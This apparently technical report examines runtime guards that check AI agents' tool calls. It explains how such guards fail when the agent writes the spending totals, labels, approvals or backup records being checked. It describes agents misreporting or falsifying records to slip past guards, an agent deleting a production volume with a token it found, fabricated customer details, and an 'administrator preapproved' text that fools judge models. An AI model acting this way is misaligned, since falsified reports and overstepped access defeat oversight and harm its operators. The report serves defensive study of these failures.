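# Runtime safety guarantees for AI agents when the agent reports the state being checked

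## How a runtime guard uses recorded state

A runtime safety guarantee for an AI agent is a statement, proved or statistical, that the agent will not cause a specified harm while software checks its actions before they take effect. One assumption behind every such guarantee, often unstated, is that the facts the software reads are true. Agents now spend money, change servers and send email, and whether an action is acceptable may depend on how much the agent has already spent or whether a person approved the change. Sometimes the only record of that spending or approval is one the agent wrote itself.

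### The agent loop and the guard

An agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that pursues a goal by issuing tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is a structured request to outside software, such as a request to delete a volume of stored data or send a payment. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a control program, the harness, gives the model its context: the user's task, the earlier tool calls and their results. The model then either issues its next tool call or signals that the task is complete. If it issues a call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and starts again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's Codex, a released product that works on software on the user's own machine.

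The model only produces requests, and other software carries them out, so a guard can allow or block each tool call before it executes. The guard is software outside the agent, and papers also call it a monitor, a gate or a shield. Developers can already buy the parts. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* documents functions that run the developer's own code when an agent calls a tool and can stop a destructive command or hold it until a person approves. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build a runtime on the split between what the model proposes and what the host application authorizes, and say that it offers no formal safety guarantee.

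Runtime guards are much more common than guarantees about them. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65.37%. But the guarantees they found cover single steps or short stretches of work, and a daily spending cap has to hold across everything the agent does that day.

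The simplest guard is a list of permitted tools, but it offers limited protection. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week." The agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money, so a list that allows the refund also lets the agent send any amount to anyone. Nobody can write the correct recipient and amount into the rule beforehand, because the agent finds them only when it reads the transaction history. A tighter guard records that history and permits a payment only if the recipient appears in it as a sender and the amount appears in it too. Against an agent that an attacker fully controls, Tiffany and colleagues found that their history-dependent policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks on Toolathlon, a benchmark with long tasks, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did.

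*LEANGUARD* (2026), another guard design, relies on the same distinction: a well-formed request can still be forbidden, depending on the backend's state, earlier actions or a prior authorization. To enforce such a rule, the guard needs somewhere to look up this information.

### Safety properties, and why the check comes first

Guards can enforce only certain kinds of rule. The relevant kind is a safety property, which informally means that some "bad thing" never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the formal version. Treat one run of a system as an endless sequence of states σ, write σᵢ for its first i states, and treat a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. P is a safety property exactly when, for every run σ,

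σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

If a run breaks the rule, it does so at some finite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A spending limit of $1,000 a day fits this description because once the agent has spent $1,001, spending less for the rest of the day doesn't remove the violation from the day's history. Alpern and Schneider use the term "liveness property" for rules such as "every failed server eventually comes back", which can't be violated at any finite point because a server may still return however long it has been down. A guard that can only block calls can do little to enforce a liveness property, since an agent that sits idle forever makes no forbidden call.

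*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a guard that monitors a program's steps and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, because it can base its decisions only on past steps and the pending one. It can't enforce every safety property, either. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but a guard can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing.

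A runtime guard keeps a small amount of state and updates it at each permitted step. Schneider's first example forbids sending messages after reading a file, and the guard needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It permits everything until the program reads a file, then moves to the second state and refuses any send. A spending guard works the same way, with a running total as its state.

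If an action cannot be undone, the guard must check it beforehand. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds a theory of agent guards around this constraint, using the example rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." Software could enforce this rule if it could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived. A guard that must decide immediately cannot enforce it, because allowing a payment means the money can't be retracted if no confirmation follows, and blocking one might stop an agent that was about to confirm. Such a guard can enforce a daily cap, c, by keeping a total, *spent*, for each recipient and day, and permitting a transfer of v only if *spent* + v ≤ c.

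In April 2026, an agent deleted a customer's production volume at the cloud host Railway, with no check before the command ran. According to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine with rights over the whole account. It sent the delete command directly to Railway's API. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API had no such delay. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, so a check made after the call can still lead to the deletion being undone. Without such a delay, safety depends on the decision made before the call.

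### True state, recorded state and agent-reported state

Ray's guard evaluates its rules on the history of actual effects. That is a reasonable idealization for a theorem, but a deployed guard can't observe those effects directly and instead reads a database, a log or a file. This report therefore distinguishes three kinds of state. The *true state* is the facts as they are in the systems the agent acts on. The *recorded state* is what the guard reads when it decides. The *agent-reported state* is the part of the recorded state that the agent wrote or could have changed.

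That last definition includes state the agent could have changed, whether or not it did. If an operator types an approval into a file the agent has permission to edit, the approval is agent-reported state, even if the agent never opened the file. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) similarly argues that trust in an audit record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Zhao adds that agents often record their own approvals.

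Agent-reported state breaks two conditions that Schneider named for a runtime guard. The guard's input must match what the program really does, correctly and completely, and the program must not be able to interfere with the guard's own state. The usual way to meet the first condition is complete mediation, which means that every consequential action passes through the guard. Complete mediation failed in the Railway deletion, which bypassed the protections that the company had built into its other surfaces. Agent-reported state causes a less visible failure, because the guard can make the wrong decision even when every call passes through it. If a developer lets an agent keep the running total in its own notes and has the guard read those notes, the program that the guard is supposed to restrain can write to the guard's memory.

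Researchers in neighbouring fields have found this problem too. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, warns that even a sound gate guarantees only the policies and conditions in its model, and that stale evidence can defeat it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals mostly with robots, describes a flawless plan verifier that gives an illusion of safety because someone forged the state it checks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies formal rules to recorded agent runs from public benchmarks, including 36,700 runs from AgentDojo. Its central finding is that the value of such checking depends as much on what the recordings contain as on how expressive the rule language is.

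The design in *SecureGARD* (2026) prevents the agent's own claims and any untrusted free text from establishing a fact that the guard relies on.

### A cloud-operations agent and its three rules

Suppose a company gives an agent charge of its cloud servers under three rules. The agent may spend at most $1,000 a day. It may delete a storage volume only if the volume has a backup and is outside production (the live systems that customers use). It needs an operator's approval for any change to production. To apply these rules, the guard needs four facts. Each fact has a system of record, which is the authoritative source for that fact.

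| Fact the guard needs | Tool calls that depend on it | Possible system of record |
|---|---|---|
| Spend so far today | Anything that costs money | The cloud provider's billing ledger |
| Whether the volume serves production | Deleting a volume; changing anything attached to it | The provider's inventory |
| Whether a backup exists | Deleting a volume | The backup service's catalogue |
| Whether an operator approved | Any change to production | The approval system, with the operator's own entry |

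Now suppose the agent keeps the spending total in a file, and the guard reads the file. By the afternoon the agent has spent $900, but the total in the file is $300. The agent proposes a computing job that costs $600. The guard adds $600 to $300 and allows the job because the result, $900, is under the $1,000 limit, but the job brings actual spending to $1,500.

The guarantee fails because it concerned dollars in the billing ledger, while the guard limited dollars in a file. The rule was sound, the code could still be proved mathematically to apply it to its input, and the guard received the call before it ran. If the file understates spending by some amount, the guard can let true spending exceed the cap by that amount. With $600 missing, it would have allowed a job of up to $700, for a total of $1,600. Overstating spending does not harm safety. Had the agent spent $300 and recorded $900,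 the guard would have blocked a legitimate job, and the company would have lost some work.

An error in a yes-or-no fact can do more damage than an error in an amount. If the spending record is $50 too low, the agent can exceed the cap by at most $50, but a single wrong label can lead to the loss of a whole volume. In this example, the label also affects two rules. If the agent has marked a production volume as "staging" (a rehearsal copy of the live system), the volume meets the first condition of the deletion rule, and the approval rule no longer applies. That leaves only the backup check, and if the guard relies on the agent for that too, no independent check remains.

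Even a true record may not establish what the rule is meant to ensure. Jer Crane of PocketOS, the startup whose data the Railway agent deleted, complained that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A record that a backup exists would be true of such a volume until the deletion, so the guard needs to check that a backup will survive the deletion.

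Approvals go wrong in a similar way. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm's agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's log contains a named user's confirmation from the agent's chat interface, but the firm's authorization server, which is supposed to issue every permission, holds none that covers the email. A guard that checked only the agent's log would have had no reason to block the email.

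### Four causes of a false report

The $300 could have got into the file in several ways, the first of which is simple error. Tiffany and colleagues list misread tool output among the reasons agents take actions their users never wanted, and an agent that writes down what it misread creates a false record. Abdelwahab remarks that agents often fail to distinguish production from staging, or mistake one for the other.

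Omissions are harder to spot because every entry in the log may be accurate. For example, an agent might launch four jobs and log only three. Zhao observes that no field in a log shows an event that nobody recorded, and digital signatures don't help because they protect only the entries that exist.

A false report can also come from injected text, meaning instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A support ticket might contain a line stating that test jobs do not count toward the daily total, and the agent might then leave them out of the total it records. Finally, the agent can misreport on purpose, writing $300 because the guard would block its job if it recorded the true figure.

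The cause matters to whoever has to repair the system, because clearer instructions may cure a misreading and do nothing about an agent that misreports on purpose. But the guard reads the same $300 from the file whichever cause is responsible, and however common each one is. A guarantee that holds whatever the agent writes in the file therefore covers all four causes, and nobody has to establish which one occurred. Tiffany and colleagues already treat actions this way. They let an adversary force the agent to propose any tool call, then check whether the policy would allow an attack. If a guard must likewise be safe for every possible entry, it can't rely on a low one, so it has to learn the day's spending from another source or refuse jobs that would have been safe.

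## Finding which checked facts the agent writes

A guard's rules rarely show which of the facts they check come from the agent. *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer that authorizes agents' actions, uses a stored system state to enforce limits on cumulative spending. It stores human approvals in the same state, and the policy treats them like any other value. The policy engine works the same way whether a billing system or the agent supplied the spending total.

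To find which checked facts the agent writes, an auditor first states the guarantee as an implication, "if these assumptions hold, this harm will not happen", and marks every assumption that depends on a record being true. The auditor then traces each of those records to everyone who can write it, which may include the agent.

### Writing the guarantee as an implication

For the $1,000 cap, let S be the true spending so far today, including the full cost of jobs still running, and let R be the total that the guard reads. Let w be the true cost of the proposed job and v the cost that the guard uses for it. The guard permits the job only if R + v ≤ 1,000. The guarantee is then:

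If every job that costs money passes through the guard, and R ≥ S and v ≥ w at every decision, then S never exceeds 1,000.

The proof takes one line, because after a permitted job the true spending is S + w ≤ R + v ≤ 1,000.

The condition R ≥ S failed when the agent's file showed $300 instead of $900. The condition v ≥ w is easier to miss. A job has no bill before it runs, so someone has to estimate its cost. If the agent puts its own estimate in the call, the guarantee depends on the agent even when R comes straight from the billing ledger. Limiting the check to today's spending also assumes that the recorded times are correct. If the agent supplies the time of each entry in the spending log, it can date an afternoon job to yesterday and so remove it from today's total.

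In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) state where such assumptions enter. Their guard, FORGE, evaluates rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One of their example rules blocks a call to a protected service unless the database contains an approval. The rule relies on the declared meaning of "approval" and does not check how the entry got there. The system's builder therefore has to intercept each action before it takes effect and supply facts that faithfully describe what happened.

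Datalog treats any fact missing from the database as false, so the wording of a rule determines which errors are dangerous. If a rule blocks a change unless there is an approval, the company loses some work when the approval is missing. But it can lose a whole volume when a production label is missing, if the rule blocks deletion only for volumes in production. An agent that could remove entries but never forge one could still bypass this deletion rule by removing the label. The auditor should therefore note which direction of error is dangerous for each fact, as the inequality R ≥ S does for spending.

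Ray builds the assumption of true facts into the definition of a guard. Counting can't settle whether an email contains personal data, for example, so Ray gives the guard access to a fixed list of predicates, written Π. A predicate is a function that answers yes or no, here from the history of actual effects and the proposed action. In what Ray calls the oracle case, every answer is correct. Call a guard sound if no stream of proposals gets a violation past it, and transparent if it never alters a stream that complies with the policy. For any policy P that at least one run satisfies, Ray proves that a guard can be both sound and transparent exactly when two conditions hold:

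- P is a safety property.
- The guard's memory (a finite set of states, plus registers and counters), together with the answers from Π, is enough to recognize every finite history that has not yet violated P.

Half of the proof shows how to build the guard, which runs the recognizer alongside the agent and blocks any action that would produce a violating history.

If the agent supplies one of the answers in Π, the guard still blocks everything that violates the policy according to Π, but it may no longer block every actual violation. Ray names one trusted supplier, an outside clock that assigns each transfer to its day. Ray also asks anyone who reports on a guard to state which predicates the guard can query and which metadata it trusts. A company that has written out its guarantee as an implication already has that list.

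### A certificate for every agent behind the guard

Ray's theorem describes what a guard can enforce if its facts are right. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, offer a statistical guarantee that also covers agents nobody has tested. They put a guard, which they call a shield, between the agent and its tools, and calculate an upper limit on the probability that any agent behind the shield causes irreversible harm during a task. A company could replace its language model without repeating the calculation.

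Their model starts from the transcript h, which contains every prompt, tool call and reply so far. Transcripts can grow without limit, so an engineer chooses a short list of predicates, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory or whether an irreversible call has run. A map φ turns the transcript into a list of the predicates' true or false values, called the abstract state s = φ(h). Three predicates give at most eight abstract states. Tool calls fall into a finite number of types, and one of them, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task.

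Baheri and Wei make four assumptions:

- **A1.** The next abstract state depends only on the current abstract state and the call: P(next state = s′ | h, a) = P(s′ | φ(h), a). Given those two, the rest of the transcript adds no information. This is the Markov property.
- **A2.** Harm is permanent. A system that enters an unsafe state never leaves it.
- **A3.** Until harm has happened, halting is always possible and always safe.
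- **A4.** The probabilities P(s′ | s, a) do not depend on which agent made the call. A file system, they point out, responds to "delete" in the same way whoever issues it, so long as the model records every argument that matters.

The shield D lists the permitted calls for each abstract state. An agent is admissible if every call it executes is on the list for the current state, and blocking all other calls makes any language model admissible. If the engineer knew P, the worst case over all admissible agents would follow by working backwards from the end of the task:

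V_k(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and V_k(s) is the highest probability of harm with k calls left. It equals 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt, and with no calls left it is 0 everywhere except in unsafe states.

In practice nobody knows P, so Baheri and Wei estimate it from logs. For each pair of state and call, the engineer lists the m states that could follow and decides, before looking at the logs, to use exactly n recorded examples. With high confidence, the true probabilities then differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most

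β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^m − 2) · N / δ ) ),

where N is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome and δ is the accepted chance that the logs mislead. With two possible outcomes, 1,000 examples, ten such pairs and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.11. The calculation then moves up to half of that, about 5.5 percentage points of probability, from the better outcome to the worse one. If the logs hold too few examples of a pair, the calculation allows any probabilities at all over the listed outcomes. Repeating the backward calculation with the most harmful probabilities that the logs allow gives a limit, V̄.

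By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every admissible agent has probability at most V̄ of causing harm within the task.

Baheri and Wei tried the method in a simulated file system. The abstract state recorded whether the agent was in a protected directory, could write, had obtained confirmation and had issued a destructive call. They built the shield from the logs of a scripted agent that never took a harmful route, then applied it to small Qwen2.5 language models and planted malicious instructions in some of the files. Without the shield, the worst of the seven agents caused harm in 84.7% of episodes. With it, no agent caused harm in any of 1,050 episodes. The shield also raised one model's task completion rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a block the model obtained the confirmation it had skipped.

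### When the agent can write a predicate

Baheri and Wei intend their predicates to record facts about the environment. In their simulation, the environment grants the confirmation, and a model can't obtain one by claiming to have it. They don't analyse an agent that can change a predicate's value through what it writes, but the consequences follow from their definitions. The map φ takes the whole transcript as input, including the agent's own messages and the contents of files it has edited. An engineer could easily define "has approval" by searching those messages or files.

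Suppose the cloud company's agent asks the operator for approval and writes the answer in a file, which φ reads. The shield permits a production change only if the file contains an approval. In the logged runs, the operator agreed half the time and the agent recorded each answer honestly, so every change with an approval on file had been approved. The engineer lists that as the only possible outcome, which makes the calculated limit on unapproved changes zero.

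The company then installs a new model, which writes "approved" whatever the operator replies. The shield receives the more permissive state and allows the change. The true probability of an unapproved change is now one half, although the certified probability is still zero.

The formal error depends on how the company records harm. If φ uses the same file to decide whether a change was unapproved, every change appears approved and the recorded state never becomes unsafe. The limit of zero is then correct, but it covers only reported harm. An incident review that relied on the same file would find nothing wrong.

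If the company instead learns about unapproved changes from the operator, harm appears in the data, but the theorem no longer applies. The same recorded state and call lead to harm half the time with the new model and never with the old one, which contradicts A4. The engineer also left the harmful outcome off the list. Adding it would not help much because the honest logs contain no example of it. With the sample size used above, the limit would rise from zero to about 5.5%, still far below one half. Baheri and Wei also allow for a small, declared departure from A1, but with a departure this large, the certificate would guarantee little.

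The engineer cannot repair the model by treating "write an approval" as a separate type of call that the shield can permit or forbid. The shield should permit that call only if the operator really has approved, and it was supposed to get that information from the file.

Blocking an action also has a different effect when the agent writes the predicate being checked. In the experiment, the blocked model obtained a real confirmation because the shield would not allow the action without one. If the model had been able to write the confirmation itself, the block would have shown it which entry was missing.

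Testing the logs won't reveal the problem. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test of A1, which checks whether the next state still depends on the previous one once the current state and call are known. The test caught the defect when they removed the confirmation predicate from their simulated file system, rejecting four of the seven state-and-call pairs that had enough data. With the predicate in place, it rejected none of fifteen. But they warn that the test can refute a set of predicates and never certify one. As long as every logged agent is honest, an approval file written by the agent contains the same entries as one written by the operator. No test on those logs can tell the two designs apart, yet a later model can still misreport if the agent writes the file.

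*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* measured the same effect by comparing a weak check of where a payee came from with a stronger one. On clean recordings of banking tasks, the two checks gave identical results, flagging 70% of successful attacks and 24% of harmless runs. With false entries planted in the record, 94% of the runs that the weak check had flagged got past it, and none of those got past the stronger one. The auditor therefore has to examine who has permission to write each fact, as well as past behaviour.

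### Tracing each fact to everyone who can write it

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) supplies a useful test for finding which checked facts the agent writes. It studies networks in which companies share data under machine-readable policies, and examines when an agent can change the policies that bind it. Suppose the agent has no "publish" action, publishing requires an approval from a separate service, and no finite sequence of the agent's actions produces such an approval. Then the agent cannot publish a policy, though it may still influence what a person publishes, for instance by drafting it.

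An auditor can similarly ask whether any sequence of actions open to the agent could make the record of a single fact differ from the truth. The comparison with the truth is necessary because agents can legitimately change records by changing the world. For example, starting a job adds a real charge to the billing ledger. The actions open to the agent include everything its credentials allow, even if nobody meant to offer it as a tool. In the Railway deletion, the agent used a token it had found on the user's machine.

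The agent's own messages fail this test. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which checks an agent's work against a written policy, treats a condition as established only when a tool result confirms it. The agent's statement is not enough, and neither is the user's for a condition that the policy depends on. Guards that use a language model as a judge are especially vulnerable to unsupported statements because they read prose. Ray took descriptions of forbidden requests and added 16 tokens (words or parts of words) claiming that an administrator had preapproved the request. At a fixed threshold, the share of violations missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. Ray wrote the added text, and the requests were bare instructions rather than live tool calls, but an agent that writes "the administrator has already approved this" next to its call gives a judge the same kind of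 input.

Risk labels can have the same problem. If the agent rates the risk of its own action in a field of the tool call, and actions rated "low risk" skip a check, the agent decides whether the check runs.

Files and stored memory need attention because the agent's old notes can later look like background knowledge. For agents that run in long loops, *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) keeps memory in a log that reveals later tampering. It still excludes summaries of each iteration from the trusted entries it feeds back to the agent. This exclusion is needed because tamper protection preserves false summaries as well as true ones. Any log that the agent can edit also counts as agent-written.

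The arguments of a tool call are harder to classify, because some are commands and others are claims. If the agent asks to delete volume 17, the agent chooses the number, but the guard can rely on it because the provider will act on the same number that the guard checked. If the call also describes volume 17 as "staging", the provider ignores that label, which may be false. Similarly, the amount of a bank transfer is a command, while the estimated cost of a computing job is a claim.

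A single check can combine facts the agent writes with facts it does not. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) enforces policies with small pieces of code that test tool arguments and database state together, so an auditor would have to examine each piece value by value. *MetaPermit* (2026) separates some of these values by design. It reduces each proposed call to five attributes and applies its rules to those. Two depend only on the user's original request, so nothing the agent reads later can affect them. The other three may also depend on arguments the agent chose. In the paper's example, an agent influenced by malicious text tries to send money to someone called Eve, and the system blocks the payment because the user's request does not justify that recipient.

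Agents also invent arguments that a user should have supplied. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on τ-bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service in which the agent must verify the customer's identity before changing anything. In one retail episode, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, and the simulated shop accepted the search and gave it access to an account. Sah and colleagues report a 93.7% rate of made-up or unsupported values in retail for one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B. They describe this figure in one place as a share of all episodes and in another as a share of safety failures, so the case is better evidence of how the failure happens than of how common it is. Dantas and colleagues add that the study's main finding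 still needs independent replication.

The John Doe search also shows that a tool result can depend on details the agent invented. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier not retrieved by an earlier tool call. The gate would accept an account number returned by this search because a tool call did retrieve it. It would catch the problem only if it also checked whether the customer had provided the name and ZIP code used in the search.

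The cloud agent could do the same with a tag, a short label that providers let customers attach to their volumes. An agent with tagging rights could tag a production volume "staging". If the guard then queries the provider's inventory, it gets an authentic reply from the right system, but the agent wrote the tag in that reply.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* measured how easily such content can mislead a guard. One rule flags a payment if the payee never appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. A similar rule covers email recipients. The researchers took 403 banking runs and 203 office runs that the rules had flagged, and added one line to each naming the attacker's account or address. When the line looked like a directory entry, the rules no longer flagged 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the office runs. When the line mentioned the account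 or address in ordinary prose, the rules still flagged every run.

The researchers then counted a payee as known only if it appeared in the response to a lookup that the agent had actually issued. This stopped every tested evasion without reducing detection or adding false alarms. In this study, an outside attacker supplied the planted line, and the researchers note that the fix would fail against someone who had compromised the tool itself. An agent with permission to edit the payee directory could defeat the fix in much the same way. It could add an entry and then look it up, and both the lookup and the response would be real.

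Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, warns that a message history can contain tool-result blocks that no tool produced. Such a block can misrepresent what a tool returned and steer the model's next step. The documentation treats a history as trusted if the application produced it or saved it in storage that only the application can write to. It mainly addresses outside callers, but the criterion applies equally to an agent that can edit its own saved sessions.

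A guard can also keep its own journal of what it has allowed. *aiAuthZ* (2026) runs the guard on a separate machine, together with its policies, keys and audit records, and the agent has no credentials to read or rewrite them. The guard counts permitted calls to each tool and refuses further calls once the count reaches a limit. The agent can't falsify that count, because the guard observes each call directly. But the agent can falsify a journal of spending if the guard adds up cost estimates that the agent writes in its calls. Such a journal also omits any spending that did not pass through the guard.

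That leaves systems of record. *LEANGUARD*, for instance, ties each proposed call to trusted evidence before it applies any policy. But an auditor can't approve a whole system, because its fields may have different writers. For example, only the cloud provider determines a volume's size and creation date, but the agent may have written its tag.

The audit of the cloud agent shows that the same fact can be agent-reported or not, depending on where the guard reads it.

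| Fact | Where the guard might read it | Who can write the content | Agent-reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend so far today | Total in the agent's notes | The agent | Yes |
| | Guard's journal of permitted jobs | The guard, copying costs from the calls | Yes, if the costs are the agent's estimates |
| | Billing ledger | The cloud provider | No |
| Cost of the proposed job | Estimate in the tool call | The agent | Yes |
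| | Provider's price list, applied to the machine and maximum running time in the call | The provider; the agent chooses what to order | No, if the provider enforces the maximum |
| Whether the volume serves production | Description in the tool call | The agent | Yes |
| | Tag in the provider's inventory | Anyone with tagging rights | Yes, if the agent has those rights |
| | Inventory field that only operators can set | Operators | No |
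| Whether a backup exists | "Backup complete" in the agent's message | The agent | Yes |
| | Output of a backup script that the agent wrote | The agent, through the script | Yes |
| | Backup service's catalogue | The backup service; the agent may choose the backup's name | No for the entry itself, yes for the name |
| Whether an operator approved | Line in a file the agent can edit | The agent and the operator | Yes |
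| | Entry in the approval system | The operator | No for the approval, yes for any description the agent supplied |

The last row is an example of the influence that Lee and Lee leave open. An operator may approve a change after reading the agent's description of it. The record of that approval is accurate, but if the agent described a production database as a test copy, the operator agreed only to changing a test copy.

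### What origin labels track

Software can do some of this tracing automatically by attaching labels to data. The method is called information-flow control, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). When the system combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label, so T combined with U gives U. FIDES treats a model's response as a combination of everything the model was given:

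label(response) = label(m₁) ⊔ label(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ),

where m₁ to mₙ are the messages and tool descriptions in the model's input and ⊔ picks the more restrictive label. A consequential call can go ahead only if the call and its arguments are all T. If an agent reads a malicious email and then tries to send a file to a stranger, the email makes the context U and FIDES blocks the call, whether or not the model noticed the attack. FIDES can also keep untrusted text out of the model's input, so that reading one email does not restrict everything that follows.

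These labels track whether untrusted data could have influenced a statement, not whether the statement is true. Suppose the cloud agent has seen only the operator's request and data from the company's own systems, all labelled T. It then writes that volume 17 has a backup, when the backup job failed. Under the formula, this false statement is also labelled T. This follows from the threat model, in which Costa and colleagues trust the language model and worry about what outsiders feed it, though they note that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, also assumes that the user, the tools and the planning model are trusted.

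FIDES addresses only one of the four causes of a false report, injected text. A misreading, a deliberate lie, or a total that leaves out a job keeps its trusted label (T) if the agent produces it in a trusted context.

Microsoft ships FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. By default, the framework treats unlabeled tool output as untrusted. But a developer can declare everything a tool returns to be trusted, and the documentation gives internal databases as an example of trusted data. If the cloud agent can write to such a database, it can store "backed up: yes" and read it back through the trusted tool, and the entry will carry a trusted label.

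Costa and colleagues also describe a richer label that would suit the audit better than T or U. It is the set of everyone who could have written the data, and combining two pieces of data takes the union of their sets. They present it for human users, but an engineer could add the agent as one of the writers. A balance the guard reads from the ledger would have the label {provider}, and the agent's restatement of it would have the label {provider, agent}. The guard could then refuse to rely on any fact whose label includes the agent.

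Such labels would have to distinguish writing an answer from asking the question. FORGE records which entity produced each event and which earlier events may have influenced it. Every tool result follows from a tool call, so when the agent makes the call, it counts as an influence on the result. A rule that rejected everything the agent had influenced would therefore also reject the ledger's reply. The guard still has to check the question, because an agent about to delete volume 17 could look up the backups of volume 16 and get a true answer about the wrong volume.

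*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) tracks origins more finely, with a separate record for each field of a call. Its gate rejects a call if a field has an unknown origin or comes from the wrong trusted source. A company could use this to let the agent write any comment on a deletion request but require the volume's status to come from the inventory.

Someone also has to write the labels. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) say that existing labels take a lot of work to produce, can be inconsistent, and may be untrustworthy when a tool supplies them. They propose requiring every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is verified. They think a company can probably trust these declarations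 from its own tools, but would need certification or a trusted vendor for tools from an open market.

Changing a label can change what a policy allows. Lee and Lee made 90 test edits to a data-sharing agreement and checked the effect of each on 344,512 requests. Six edits changed only the classification of a data field and left the policy's text alone. All six changed what the policy allowed, but an automatic check that compared the old and new policy texts flagged none of them. Similarly, if the cloud agent could edit the list of trusted sources, it could add its own notes file, and the guard would keep applying the same three rules to whatever the file contained.

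## How often agents misreport what they did

An audit of write access shows which records an agent could falsify, but not how often agents do so. Researchers have mostly measured a related problem, which is how often an agent's account of its finished work is wrong. None of the studies below had a guard reading that account, but a guard that accepts "backup complete" from an agent's notes relies on the same kind of statement. The results range from almost no false reports to false reports in more than half of all runs, and much of the variation comes from what each team counted and the total it divided by.

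### Claims of success after a failed task

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for runs where an agent claimed success but the environment showed that it had failed. The larger data set was 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation that succeeded τ-bench. Eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, handled requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom provider. A program marks a run as failed if the simulated systems don't end in the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's closing message. For example, a message that a refund had been processed counted as a false success, and one that transferred the customer to a human counted as an honest failure. A person who relabelled 200 of the failures agreed with 91.5% of the original labels.

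There were 616 false successes, 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. The 6% tells a customer how often the service will mislead them. For a guard that allows deletion only after the agent reports a backup, the relevant rate is closer to the 36%, because the guard exists for cases where there is no backup, and it fails when the agent reports one anyway. Even if backups almost always succeed, so that nearly every "backup complete" is true, the guard may still allow a third of the deletions it was supposed to stop.

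False successes made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains but only 3% in telecom. Airline and retail are single-control domains, in which only the agent can change the records. Telecom is a dual-control domain, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. If the agent says a phone is repaired, the customer may reply that it still has no signal. Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false success, but doesn't claim to have shown it. There was only one dual-control domain, it produced just 15 false successes, and troubleshooting a phone differs from refunding a ticket in other ways too. If the explanation is right, the cloud-operations agent, like the airline agent, lacks this check whenever the operator learns about backups only from the agent.

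The rate of false successes also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. In its false successes, it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani's other data set is closer to a record that a guard might read. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps, the agent ends its work by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", since the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. Of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in the field, 1,425, or 75.8%, were marked "success". This rate covers only failed runs, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents misreport overall. The same two designs wrote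 "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success entries were false. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, were old, and newer ones would probably fail fewer of these tasks.

In a typical false success in AppWorld, the agent read data repeatedly, changed nothing, and then claimed the task was complete. The rate was lower in the shopping app (65%) than in the music app (95%), perhaps because a missing order is harder to hide.

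### Language models as judges of other models' reports

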